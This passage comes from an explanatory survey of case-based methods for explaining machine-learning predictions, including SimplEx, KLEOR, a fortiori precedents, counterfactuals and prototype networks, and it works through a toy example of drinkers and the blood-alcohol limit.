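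Caicedo and colleagues retrieved eight neighbours for each of 10,000 photos from 200 classes. On average, 71.3% of the neighbours came from the right class, compared with 65.4% for raw activations. (They define "right" as the predicted class, but their discussion of the errors makes sense only if they used the true class.)

One of the photos showed a picket fence, which the network classified as a space heater with 90% confidence. The four NObSP neighbours shown were all space heaters, whose grids look rather like fence slats. The neighbours by raw activations included two picket fences. So NObSP, which followed the prediction more closely, gave the reader less chance of noticing the error. Caicedo and colleagues suggest using both kinds of neighbours when checking a model, which seems sensible because a disagreement between them is a warning.

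### Rebuilding the query from several cases

The methods so far compare the query with one case at a time. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduces SimplEx, which instead approximates the query's embedding with a mixture of cases. The user chooses a set of reference cases, called the *corpus*. SimplEx gives each case a share between 0 and 1, with all shares adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the cases' embeddings is as close as possible to the query's embedding. The remaining distance is called the *residual*.

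The idea can easily be checked on the seven drinkers, using units and body weight in place of an embedding. A mixture of 15/18 of A, 2/18 of B and 1/18 of F comes to exactly 12 units and 70 kg. So does a mixture of 14/16 of A, 1/16 of C and 1/16 of F. Crabbé and colleagues note that the answer may not be unique, and here the reader sees either B, who was over the limit, or C, who was under it, depending on the mixture. Such ties should be rarer with embeddings of hundreds of numbers. No mixture would match a query who weighs 100 kg, because none of the seven weighs more than 88 kg. The large residual would show the reader that the corpus contains nobody like the query.

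SimplEx mixes embeddings rather than the original inputs because it assumes that the network's last step is linear. The shares that rebuild the embedding then also rebuild the score for each class. If the query's embedding is 60% one patient's and 40% another's, its scores are 60% of the first patient's plus 40% of the second's.

Crabbé and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 American patients, and on a handwritten-digit classifier, with a corpus of 1,000 images. In both tests, about five cases were enough to rebuild the embeddings almost perfectly. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse as more neighbours were added. This is expected because SimplEx chooses the shares to minimise the error that the test measures, while a plain average doesn't.

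The result for the residual is more useful. In a mix of 100 British and 100 American patients, with an American corpus, a large residual identified the British patients better than the alternatives did. In one example, the model's prediction for a British patient was wrong. With the American corpus, the patients in the mixture were very similar and the model was right about all of them. With the British corpus, the model was wrong about the most important patient in the mixture, so a British doctor would have had a reason to doubt the prediction. This single example doesn't show how often a corpus would reveal an error.

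### Testing the similarity measures

With so many measures available, a developer needs some way to rule out the bad ones. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, propose three minimum requirements:

- *Model randomisation test*: the ranking of cases should change if random numbers replace what the model has learned. If it doesn't, the measure isn't using the model.
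- *Identical class test*: the most similar case should belong to the class predicted for the query. As Tohoku University (2021) put it in a press release on the work, users would not accept a picture of a dog as the reason for classifying another picture as a cat.
- *Identical subclass test*: the most similar case should also belong to the same subclass. For example, if a model has learned only to separate animals from vehicles, the explanation for a cat should be another cat and not a frog.

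Many leading measures, including very popular ones, failed at least some of these requirements. The best was the cosine similarity of *gradients*. The gradient for a case lists how much the model's error on that case would change with each parameter. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, so two cases with gradients in the same direction would move the parameters in the same direction. Seldon, a company whose software includes the method, describes it as finding images that are similar according to "how the model sees them".

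The cosine matters here because it ignores the length of the gradients. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), one case has (0.9, 0.1) and another has (3, 4). Multiplying the gradients item by item and adding up the results gives 0.9 for the first case and 3 for the second, so the second ranks higher because its numbers are large. The first ranks higher by cosine, with 0.99 against 0.6. Cases that the model fits badly tend to have large gradients, which probably helps explain why Nematov and colleagues kept finding such cases in the explanations for unrelated queries.

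Passing the tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. A gradient depends on the case's label as well as its input, so two identical photos with different labels have different gradients. This gives gradient measures a built-in advantage on the identical class test. A measure also scores better on this test for showing space heaters when the model has mistaken a fence for a space heater. A measure that passed perfectly would show only cases from the predicted class, as a class filter does. In the bird study by Nguyen and colleagues, showing only the predicted species made users accept more of the wrong predictions.

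*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) examines similar randomisation tests for attribution maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, and finds that maps made from random noise easily score well. A random ranking of cases could also pass, since it would change when the model did. Hanawa and colleagues say that their tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility. The tests are best used to reject measures that fail, and a measure that passes still needs other evidence.

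### Similar cases and cases the model used

*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) gives a way to measure the faithfulness of case-based explanations. An explanation is fully faithful when it shows every training case the model consulted to make the prediction.

An ordinary neural network calculates a prediction from its parameters without looking up any training cases, so deleting the training data after training would not change its predictions. The training cases did shape the parameters, but finding out which cases mattered most requires measuring their influence, and the most similar case may not be the most influential.

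Even a similarity measure taken from the network shows at best that the network processes a case and the query similarly. Kenny and Keane accept this and describe their twin-systems as much closer to justification than to transparency. A developer can truthfully say that a case was used to make a prediction only if the model predicts from cases.

### Models that predict from cases

k-NN on the original attributes is such a model, but it usually does worse than a neural network on images and text. Several groups have therefore kept the network's embedding and replaced only its last step.

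In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019), every training case votes for its own label with weight e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the embeddings of the case and the query. The probability of a class is its share of the total vote. For example, if A, B and C were the only cases, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the query, their votes would be 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11. A and B were over the limit, so the probability of "over" would be 1.15 out of 1.25, or about 92%.

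Card and colleagues train the network with this rule, so it learns embeddings that make the vote accurate. During training, each case's prediction comes only from the votes of other cases in the same small batch. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where case B helped to classify itself.

They compared the method with ordinary networks of the same size on nine datasets. On eight of them, the accuracies differed by at most 0.003. The table shows five of the nine, and its last two columns show how often the nearest cases alone give the same prediction as the full vote.

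| Dataset | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy of case-based version | Agreement, 5 nearest cases | Agreement, 100 nearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Forest types (Covertype) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

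For photos and film reviews, five cases nearly always point to the model's prediction, but for forest types they would point to a different one nearly a quarter of the time. Even where agreement is high, a short list is only an approximation. Card and colleagues found that, for most queries, they had to count the votes of a substantial proportion of the training data before the remaining cases could no longer change the outcome, so a fully faithful explanation would be far too long to read.

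The probability depends only on each class's share of the votes, not on how strong the votes are, so a query far from every training case can still get a probability of 92%. In one example, the model correctly recognised a pair of wide-legged trousers, but the nearest training images had very low weights because such trousers were rare in the data. Showing the weights next to the cases would give the reader a reason to be careful.

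Su and colleagues extract embeddings from a trained language model, without retraining it, and give them to a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box. One version is k-NN with five equally weighted neighbors. They tested it on detecting toxic statements and on deciding whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. Across three language models, the wrapper's accuracy ranged from 0.77% below the original model's to 0.96% above it.

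Accuracy hides some larger differences, however. With DeBERTa, one of the language models, the wrapper's recall on toxic statements was 5.63% lower, so it missed more of them, although it also raised fewer false alarms. A content moderator might well care more about that difference than about accuracy.

Since exactly five cases vote, an explanation that shows all five is fully faithful, but the model would often make the same prediction without them. Su and colleagues looked for sets of training cases whose removal would change the prediction, starting with the nearest cases that supported it. For k-NN, they had to remove a median of 211 cases for the toxic statements and about 78 for the sentence pairs, because each time they removed a voting case, the next nearest one replaced it and usually voted the same way.

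The seven drinkers show the same effect on a small scale. Without A, the three nearest cases are B, D and C, and the prediction is still "over". It changes to "under", by a vote of 1.475 to 0.80, only when B is removed too. A reader who sees only A, B and D can't tell whether the next few cases would support the same prediction.

Another of their wrappers groups the training data into two or three clusters and gives the query the label of the nearest one. This is a simple method related to the prototype networks in a later section. It reduced accuracy by at most 2.82%, but a faithful explanation would have to show every case in the cluster. Changing a prediction on the toxic statements required removing a median of 6,377 of the 6,980 training cases.

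Dong and colleagues use the same approach for images, running k-NN on ResNet18's embeddings. With ten neighbours, k-NN was about as accurate as the network and sometimes more accurate. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer but little on the number of neighbours. Middle layers worked best for handwritten digits and clothing. For photos of objects, only layers 16 and 19 matched the network, and accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. These comparisons use the test images, so using them to pick the best of the 20 layers would somewhat overstate that layer's accuracy.

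### Explaining the wrapper instead of the network

One objection to a wrapper is that it explains its own prediction, which may differ from the network's even when the two are similarly accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. On those inputs, the wrapper's cases explain a prediction the network didn't make.

Su and colleagues agree that the wrapper's predictions can differ from the network's. They propose using the wrapper's prediction in place of the network's, not as an approximation of it, so that the explanation applies to the prediction people act on. They argue that this loses little accuracy.

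This is a good answer for a developer who can still choose the model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made, such as refusing a loan last year. Running a wrapper afterwards would produce another post hoc explanation, with the same doubts about faithfulness as a twin-system.

Even when the wrapper does make the decision, the explanation covers only the last step: it shows which cases contributed to the decision but not why the network placed them near the query. Card and colleagues concede that this is still difficult to explain for their own model. Dong and colleagues looked at the neighbours of a cat photo and inferred that the model relied on the shape of the face and ears. They may be right, but the neighbours were all cats and would have had similar faces and ears whatever features the model relied on.

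The embedding also depends on training cases that have no vote in the prediction. Su and colleagues note that their language models learned from the entire training set, and that removing cases in their experiment changed only the vote, not the embedding. Retraining the language model without the same 211 cases could move the remaining cases within the embedding, and might change the prediction.

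## Cases between the query and the decision boundary

Case A is the most similar to the 70 kg query, but the marginal case B justifies the prediction "over" better, because the person in B drank less and weighed more than the person in the query. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argue more generally in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that the nearest case may not be the best one to show, and that a case between the query and the decision boundary is more convincing.

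### If B was over, then all the more are you

If B was over the limit, then the query is even more clearly over it. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. For a prediction of "under", the directions reverse. Someone who weighs 90 kg and drank 5 units should be shown case C, a person who weighed 8 kg less, drank 2 units more and was still under the limit.

The argument rests on the unstated premise that each attribute pushes the outcome in a known direction, whatever the other attributes are. This is plausible for units and body weight, but it fails in several ways elsewhere.

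Some attributes have an effect that reverses as their value increases. In Nugent and Cunningham's example, blood alcohol rises and then falls after a person stops drinking, so someone who stopped an hour earlier than the person in the query could be nearer to the limit or further from it.

Attributes can also interact. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older example in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but a person might be glad to run in warm rain. Many attributes, such as the brightness of one pixel in a photo of a bird, have no direction.

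Even when the direction of every attribute's effect is known, some attributes of a case can support the argument while others weaken it. Cummins and Bridge describe an explanation case in which the person weighed more and drank less than the person in the query, but also ate a smaller meal. The meal weakens the argument because an emptier stomach could explain why that person was over the limit. The doctoral thesis *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* addresses this by adding text to the case, which can identify the attributes that don't support the argument. The text can't cover attributes missing from the data, such as how long B took to drink the 9 units.

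### Scoring cases by how well they explain

Doyle and colleagues replace similarity with *explanation utility*. A case from a different class than the prediction scores 0. Any other case gets a score for each attribute, and its total is the weighted average of these scores, as with similarity. Unlike similarity scores, these scores depend on whether the case's value is above or below the query's. An expert draws a curve for each attribute and each predicted class. For units and the prediction "over", the curve is high for cases where the person drank less than in the query, falling gently as the difference grows, and it drops for cases where the person drank more.

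Suppose an expert decides that a difference in the helpful direction should cost a quarter of what it costs in ordinary similarity, and a difference in the unhelpful direction four times as much, with a minimum score of 0. For the 70 kg query, the four "over" cases then score as follows:

| Case | Score on units | Score on weight | Explanation utility | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9625 | 0.975 | 0.97 | 0.875 |
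| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| F | 0.8875 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.675 |
| D | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

B now ranks first, but the order depends on the expert's numbers. If unhelpful differences carried the same penalty as in ordinary similarity, A would score 0.975, slightly higher than B.

Cummins and Bridge report that an expert compared the highest-utility case with the nearest neighbour nine times and preferred the highest-utility case eight times. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. An expert choosing by coin toss would prefer the highest-utility case at least eight times about 2% of the time, but this is only one expert's opinion on nine pairs.

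The main drawback is the work of drawing the curves. Two attributes and two classes need four curves, and the Dublin data, with five attributes, need ten. Each field also needs its own curves. For bronchiolitis, an infection of the lungs in young children, doctors wanted utility to fall much more steeply as the age of the child in the case moved away from the patient's.

### KLEOR and the nearest miss

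Cummins and Bridge wanted to find the same kind of case without the curves. Their method, KLEOR (Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval), uses only the classifier's existing similarity measure. It starts from two cases. The *nearest hit* is the case most similar to the query among those with the predicted class, here A. The *nearest miss* is the most similar case with a different class, here C. The decision boundary should lie between the query and the nearest miss, so a case of the predicted class in that gap should be marginal.

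KLEOR has three variants, all of which choose a case of the predicted class:

- *Sim-Miss* takes the case most similar to the nearest miss.
- *Global-Sim* does the same, but considers only cases that are more similar to the query than the nearest miss is.
- *Attr-Sim* counts, for each case, the attributes on which the case is more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. It takes the case with the highest count and breaks ties by similarity to the nearest miss.

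C's similarity to the query is 0.775 in total, 0.75 on units and 0.80 on weight. The table shows how the "over" cases compare.

| Case | Similarity to query | Similarity to C | Closer to query than C is? | Attributes closer than C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.975 | 0.75 | yes | 2 |
| B | 0.875 | 0.90 | yes | 2 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.575 | yes | 1 |
| F | 0.675 | 0.70 | no | 0 |

All three variants choose B.

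The extra conditions matter when the classes have less regular shapes. Suppose an eighth drinker, H, weighed 85 kg, drank 16 units and was over the limit, but somebody mistyped the 16 as 6. H's similarity to C is 0.95, so Sim-Miss would now choose H. Global-Sim would reject H, whose similarity to the query is only 0.725, and keep B. Attr-Sim is meant to fix a weakness of Global-Sim, which D illustrates. D drank 18 units, further from the query's 12 than C's 7, but passes the Global-Sim test because a similar body weight makes up for the difference.

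For a numeric attribute, the Attr-Sim condition limits how far a value is from the query's but not in which direction. For units drunk, the query's value is 12 and that of the nearest miss, C, is 7, so any value between 7 and 17 passes, including A's 13. Cummins and Bridge therefore aren't quite right that the condition is equivalent to requiring a value between the query's and the nearest miss's. A developer could easily require that instead, and then A would pass on neither attribute and B would pass on both.

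The difference shows when the noise-removal algorithm described earlier deletes B along with F. All three variants then choose A, who drank more than the person in the query and is therefore weak evidence. With the stricter condition, Attr-Sim would find no suitable case, and the system could report that.

### When the nearest miss is on the wrong side

Sometimes the nearest miss doesn't lie across the boundary at all. Take five people who all weigh 70 kg, and a query who drank 12 units:

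| Units drunk | 7 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | under | over | under | over | over |

The people in the three nearest cases drank 13, 14 and 15 units, and these cases vote "over" by two to one. The nearest miss is the person who drank 13, so Sim-Miss would choose the person who drank 14. That case doesn't help someone who drank 12.

Cummins and Bridge therefore use a corrected nearest miss, "the nearest miss that lies over the boundary", which must be less similar to the nearest hit than the query is. The nearest hit is the person who drank 14 units. The 13-unit drinker is ruled out because they are only 1 unit away from that person, while the query is 2 units away. The corrected nearest miss is the person who drank 7 units, and Sim-Miss then rightly picks the one who drank 8. The correction changes nothing in the main dataset, because C is much less similar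 to A (0.75) than the query is (0.975).

Two other remedies are to classify with a single neighbour, which may be less accurate, and to remove noise beforehand. Cummins and Bridge use the corrected nearest miss in all their tests.

### The test on Dublin drinkers

Cummins and Bridge compared explanation utility with the three variants on their 127 pub-goers. When a method found no suitable case, it showed the nearest hit instead. This happened for 5% of queries with explanation utility, 20% with Sim-Miss, 41% with Global-Sim and 24% with Attr-Sim.

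The figure for Sim-Miss is higher than expected, since some case of the predicted class is always the most similar to the nearest miss. Presumably, the 20% are queries with no corrected nearest miss. This can happen when the query is so unusual that every case of the other class is closer to the nearest hit than the query is. If so, the fallback gives no warning for the queries where a reader most needs one.

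All three KLEOR variants chose the same case 43% of the time, but they agreed with explanation utility for only 4% to 6% of queries. To find out which cases were better, Cummins and Bridge asked 30 staff and students in their department to make six comparisons each. In each comparison, the person saw a drinker, the prediction and two cases chosen by different methods, and said which case was more convincing.

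| Methods compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss and explanation utility | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Attr-Sim and explanation utility | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Global-Sim and explanation utility | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Sim-Miss and Global-Sim | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Attr-Sim and Global-Sim | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim | 14 | 14 | 2 |

The simplest method did surprisingly well against curves designed by people. Sixteen participants had already heard about marginal explanations from the researchers, but this doesn't seem to be the reason, because the other 14 preferred Sim-Miss to explanation utility by 13 to 1. Cummins and Bridge concede that their curves may have been wrong for this data, and add that finding the right ones would take even more work, which counts in favour of KLEOR. Both kinds of method also treated meals crudely, with "none" equally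 different from "snack" and "full meal".

The study is weaker evidence for marginal cases in general than the table suggests. All four methods look for marginal cases, and the researchers left out every comparison in which a method fell back on the nearest hit. So the 180 comparisons show which way of finding a marginal case people prefer. The claim that a marginal case is better than the nearest one still depends mostly on the expert's nine choices. The result is also limited because participants saw only correct predictions.

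### Noisy cases and convincing cases

Noisy cases tend to be marginal, so KLEOR is likely to find them. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that KLEOR is at greater risk of this than explanation utility because it picks the most marginal case. Global-Sim and Attr-Sim rejected the misprint H, but they would not reject every such error. If a 79 kg person drank 18 units and somebody typed 8, the record would pass every condition and displace B in all three variants.

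Worse, the error makes the case more persuasive. If the record is right, a person who was over the limit after 8 units is a better argument than B. Readers who know the data may be able to allow for such errors. Cummins and Bridge noticed that an expert in epidemiology took into account which recorded values were unreliable when he judged their explanations, which a driver in a bar could not do.

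They suggest taking the cases that pass the conditions and choosing the one closest to the query instead of the one closest to the nearest miss. With the 79 kg misprint in the pool, this would make Attr-Sim return A, because A passes the condition as written. With the stricter condition it would return B, so the two repairs work best together.

Another objection is that the explanation isn't faithful, because the classifier uses a vote of the nearest neighbours, while KLEOR may justify the result with a case that was not among them. Cummins and Bridge reply that the loss of faithfulness is not major and that people found the cases quite convincing. Their first point is reasonable for k-NN, where the explanation at least uses the same data and similarity measure as the classifier. Their second point doesn't answer the objection, since people can find an explanation convincing whether or not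 it reflects how the model works.

Leake offers a better defence, which is that cases can support an answer regardless of how the model reached it. The value of an all-the-more argument then depends on how often real data contradict it.

### Precedents that force an outcome

In law and AI research, *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) treats training cases as court precedents and a prediction as a decision in a new case. A precedent *forces* its outcome on a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome on every attribute. B forces "over" on the 70 kg query, but A does not, because the person in the query drank less than the person in A. The method needs no similarity measure, but it does need the direction of each attribute, meaning which outcome higher values favour. The paper takes this from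 the correlation between the attribute and the outcome in the data.

If no precedent forces the outcome, the method builds an argument between two sides. In one example, a model predicts that Charlie, a phone company customer, will stay. One side cites Alice, who stayed. The other side objects that Alice received a gift and Charlie didn't, which makes Charlie more likely to leave. The first side replies that Charlie came to a recent company event, which is supposed to make up for the gift. This reply is weak, since Alice came too. The other side then cites Bob, who left, and the first side points out that Bob had an expensive subscription and Charlie doesn't. The prediction counts as justified when the objector has no moves left.

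In a test with 3,516 phone customers, about 69% had a forcing precedent, meaning one with no relevant difference from them. But some customers may also have had a precedent that forced the opposite outcome. The misprinted case H creates such a conflict among the drinkers. H was over the limit with a recorded 6 units and 85 kg, so C, with 7 units and 82 kg, should also have been over, but C was under.

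Peters and colleagues calculated the share of cases they would have to delete from each of six datasets to remove all such conflicts. It was 0% for fraudulent online payments, 3% for university admissions, 8% for phone customers, 15% for missed medical appointments, 17% for US Supreme Court decisions and 21% for reoffending.

Van Woerkom and colleagues also studied reoffending, using data from COMPAS, a system that US courts use to assess risk. Only 8% of their 5,873 cases were free of conflicts. The two groups prepared their data differently, but even without that difference, the 8% would be compatible with the 21%, because one unusual case can conflict with thousands of others. For example, a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences did not reoffend. Under the all-the-more rule, his case requires the prediction "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people, but 1,765 of them did reoffend.

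Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending doesn't follow precedent, since one person's behaviour sets no standard for anyone else's. They expect precedent to fit *judgements* of risk better, since rating a 24-year-old with 10 prior offences as a lower risk than a 30-year-old with 5 would look like a mistake. Arguments from precedent should also suit drink driving, because chance affects a breath reading much less than it affects reoffending.

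Peters and colleagues score each precedent by its support in the rest of the data instead of deleting cases. The simplest score takes all the cases a precedent applies to, including itself, and gives the share that actually had the precedent's outcome. B scores 3 out of 3, and H scores 4 out of 5 because C contradicts it. The version they recommend is also higher for precedents that apply to many cases, so H (0.62) scores above B (0.55). A misprint that makes a case more marginal also makes it apply to more people, so this score does not reliably protect against such errors in a small pool. In their six datasets, though, it removed nearly all the conflicting precedents.

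They state that such justifications do not explain the model's actual behaviour, and only show the assumptions under which its decision can be justified. For organisations that can't share their training data, they also tried using the model's earlier predictions as precedents in place of the true labels. They say this brings the justification closer to the model, but a reader would then be checking the model's prediction against its other predictions rather than against a breath test.

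### "If only" and "even if"

A *counterfactual* case, which is similar to the query but has a different class, can also explain a prediction. It shows what would have had to be different: "if only you had drunk 7 units and weighed 82 kg, like C, you would have been under". A *semi-factual* case has the same class as the query despite a difference that might have changed the class: "even if you had drunk only 9 units and weighed 76 kg, like B, you would have been over". Many systems generate artificial cases, but B and C are real people from the data.

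Poché and colleagues define the counterfactual as the closest training case for which the model makes a different prediction, and the semi-factual as the furthest one for which it makes the same prediction. Taken literally, the second definition selects D from the seven drinkers, who drank 18 units. The resulting explanation, "Even if you had drunk 18 units, you would have been over", is true but useless. Poché and colleagues therefore also require a semi-factual to be close to the decision boundary and in the direction of the counterfactual, which selects B again.

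Poché and colleagues cite psychological research in which counterfactuals strengthened the link people saw between a cause and its effect, while semi-factuals weakened it. A driver who sees only B might conclude that a few units make no difference. Showing B and C together places the boundary somewhere between 7 units at 82 kg and 9 units at 76 kg. In more complicated data, a line from one case to the other may cross the boundary several times, so the pair can make the model look simpler than it is.

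Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, prefer counterfactuals because people can use them to decide what to do. In their example, an 80 kg man is over the alcohol limit after drinking 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach. A good counterfactual is an otherwise identical man who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A bad one is a woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal, because she differs from him in four ways.

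They take the good case to mean that the man could be under the limit if he stopped drinking for 30 minutes. This conclusion is risky because the other man spread his drinks over a longer time, whereas this one has already drunk his, and his blood alcohol may still be rising. A recorded counterfactual describes somebody else, so it works as advice only if the reader can make the same change.

Good counterfactuals are also hard to find. Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two attributes. They compared all pairs of cases with different classes in 20 well-known datasets, and in nearly every dataset fewer than 1% of the pairs qualified. The pairs usually differed in more than five attributes.

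This somewhat overstates the problem. Keane and Smyth counted any difference between values, so 80 kg and 80.1 kg did not match. And a query needs only one good counterfactual, however many bad ones there are. But even when they treated values within 1% to 2% of each other as equal, only about 11% of the cases in five datasets had a good counterfactual.

The limit of two attributes comes from experiments on how people learn categories, and Keane and Smyth say it needs more testing with users. The limit also applies regardless of how large the differences are. The drinkers have only two attributes, so every "under" case counts as good for the 70 kg query, including E, who drank 8 units less and weighed 18 kg more.

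When a query has no good counterfactual, Keane and Smyth's program tries to build one using a similar case that has one. It notes which attributes differ between that case and its counterfactual, copies the counterfactual's values for those attributes into the query, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. If it doesn't, the program tries values from other nearby cases. This raised the share of queries with a good counterfactual from 11% to just under 94%.

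Every value in the result comes from a real person, which makes the combination more plausible than one produced by random changes. But nobody in the data has that combination, and the model assigns its class. So for most queries, a developer has to choose between a real person who differs from the query in many ways and an invented one who differs in one or two.

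## Typical cases of the predicted class

Because case B lies close to the decision boundary, it is a good argument for "over" but a poor guide to what people over the limit are usually like. To learn that, a reader needs a *prototype*, which is a case or an averaged composite that represents the typical member of a class.

A simple composite takes the median of each attribute. For the four "over" drinkers, the medians are 11 units and 67 kg. Nobody in the data has these values. The closest real case is A, with a similarity of 0.925, followed by B (0.875), D (0.80) and F (0.725). Poché and colleagues use "prototype" only for real cases, so they would apply it to A but not to the composite. Without F's misprint, the composite would be at 13 units, but A would still be the closest case.

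A is also the nearest case to the usual 70 kg query, which hides the difference between the two criteria. A person who drank 17 units and weighs 65 kg shows it better. The classifier predicts "over", and each criterion selects a different case:

| Criterion | Case | Units | Weight (kg) | Similarity to this query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | D | 18 | 64 | 0.967 |
| Typical | A | 13 | 70 | 0.858 |
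| Marginal | B | 9 | 76 | 0.708 |

The nearest case changes with the query, and so can the marginal one. The typical case depends only on the predicted class.

### Prototypes and criticisms

One median can describe a class badly. If half of the people over the limit were light and drank a little, and the other half were heavy and drank a lot, the median would fall between the two groups, where there might be nobody at all. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore choose several real cases whose distribution matches that of the data. Their method, MMD-critic, is named after the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of cases differ:

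MMD² = average similarity among the prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and cases + average similarity among the cases

In symbols, with m prototypes z, n cases x and a similarity function k:

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The last term doesn't depend on the prototypes. To make MMD² small, the prototypes must be similar to the data but not to one another, so that they don't all represent the same group. The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers MMD² the most.

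We can try this on the four "over" drinkers, using the similarity measure from earlier sections. A's average similarity to the four, including itself, is 0.831, and the average over all pairs is 0.784. With A as the only prototype, MMD² is 1 − 2 × 0.831 + 0.784 = 0.122. It is 0.172 with B, 0.247 with D and 0.322 with F, so the program picks A.

It then looks for *criticisms*, which are cases where the prototypes match the data worst. For each remaining case, it subtracts the average similarity to the prototypes from the average similarity to all the cases, and picks the cases with differences furthest from zero. The differences are −0.044 for B, −0.056 for D and 0.081 for F, so it picks F, the record with the misprint. When the user asks for several criticisms, an extra term keeps them different from one another.

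A criticism can be either an error or a correct but unusual record, such as the photos of dogs in costumes that were among the criticisms for one breed. As with noise removal, a person has to look at the record to tell which it is.

Prototypes alone mislead because they make a class look more uniform than it is. Someone who sees only A might conclude that people over the limit drink about 13 units, and would be surprised by B. Adding more prototypes does not reliably fix this. A second prototype for the "over" class would be F, so the reader would see a typing error presented as typical.

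Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new photo to one of six groups of animals, such as red foxes or kit foxes. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, 55% with randomly chosen photos and 56% with a large set of photos. They were fastest with prototypes only, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 when they also saw criticisms. The study had only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raises in slides about it. The advantage of prototypes over random photos is plausible, but the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

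MMD-critic has a more basic limit as an explanation of a prediction because it analyses only the data, so two models that disagreed about every query would get the same prototypes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classifies it as a "before the model" method for this reason. A developer can make the prototypes depend on the model by changing the similarity function. DEEL-AI's software version, *MMDCritic*, can compare cases by their embeddings in a chosen layer of a network, and has a separate command for finding prototypes relevant to a particular query.

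*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) instead measures similarity between cases with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In its tests, which included blood-alcohol data, the criticisms had much higher outlier scores than the prototypes. This confirms that the method finds unusual cases, as intended, but doesn't show that those cases help a reader.

### Networks that classify with prototypes

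Some networks use prototypes to make the prediction. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, built to identify birds by their parts. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is the embedding of a small patch of a training photo, such as a woodpecker's head. To classify a new photo, the network takes three steps:

1. It divides the photo into a 7 × 7 grid and calculates an embedding for each position.
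2. It compares every prototype with all 49 positions and keeps the highest similarity.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the points for each species. The species with the most points wins.

In the published example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The red-bellied woodpecker gets 32.736 points in total, and the red-cockaded woodpecker gets 16.886. The explanation displays three of the prototypes for the winning species, which together contribute 16.929 points, so it shows only about half of the evidence.

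ProtoPNet learns its prototypes as lists of numbers during training, then replaces each with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that each prototype corresponds to part of a real photo. Training also rewards prototypes for being unlike other species, so they may show what distinguishes a species rather than what is typical of it. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary networks.

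Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, apply the idea to electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A patient can have several heart conditions at once, so the network decides separately on each of 71 labels. It has three branches, because doctors look for different things in a recording:

- The rhythm branch covers 16 labels and compares whole recordings.
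- The morphology branch covers 52 labels and compares the shape of the signal over stretches of about a second.
- The global branch covers three labels, such as electrolyte disturbances, that affect the entire recording in all 12 leads.

For example, the network diagnosed one patient with a heart attack in a particular region of the heart. Its explanation matched the patient's signal between 5 and 5.9 seconds with part of another patient's recording from the training data, so a doctor can compare the two.

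Sethi and colleagues measure accuracy by the chance that a recording with a condition scores higher than one without it, averaged over the labels. ProtoECGNet reached 0.913, compared with 0.925 for the best ordinary network they trained. A cardiologist and an internist rated how well each prototype represented its condition, on a scale of 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 and the internist's 3.59. These ratings are evidence that the prototypes are reasonable examples. But neither doctor saw new recordings or predictions, so the ratings don't show whether doctors would agree that a patient's recording resembles the prototype, or whether the explanations improve diagnosis, which Sethi and colleagues leave to a future study.

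### Similar to the network, different to the reader

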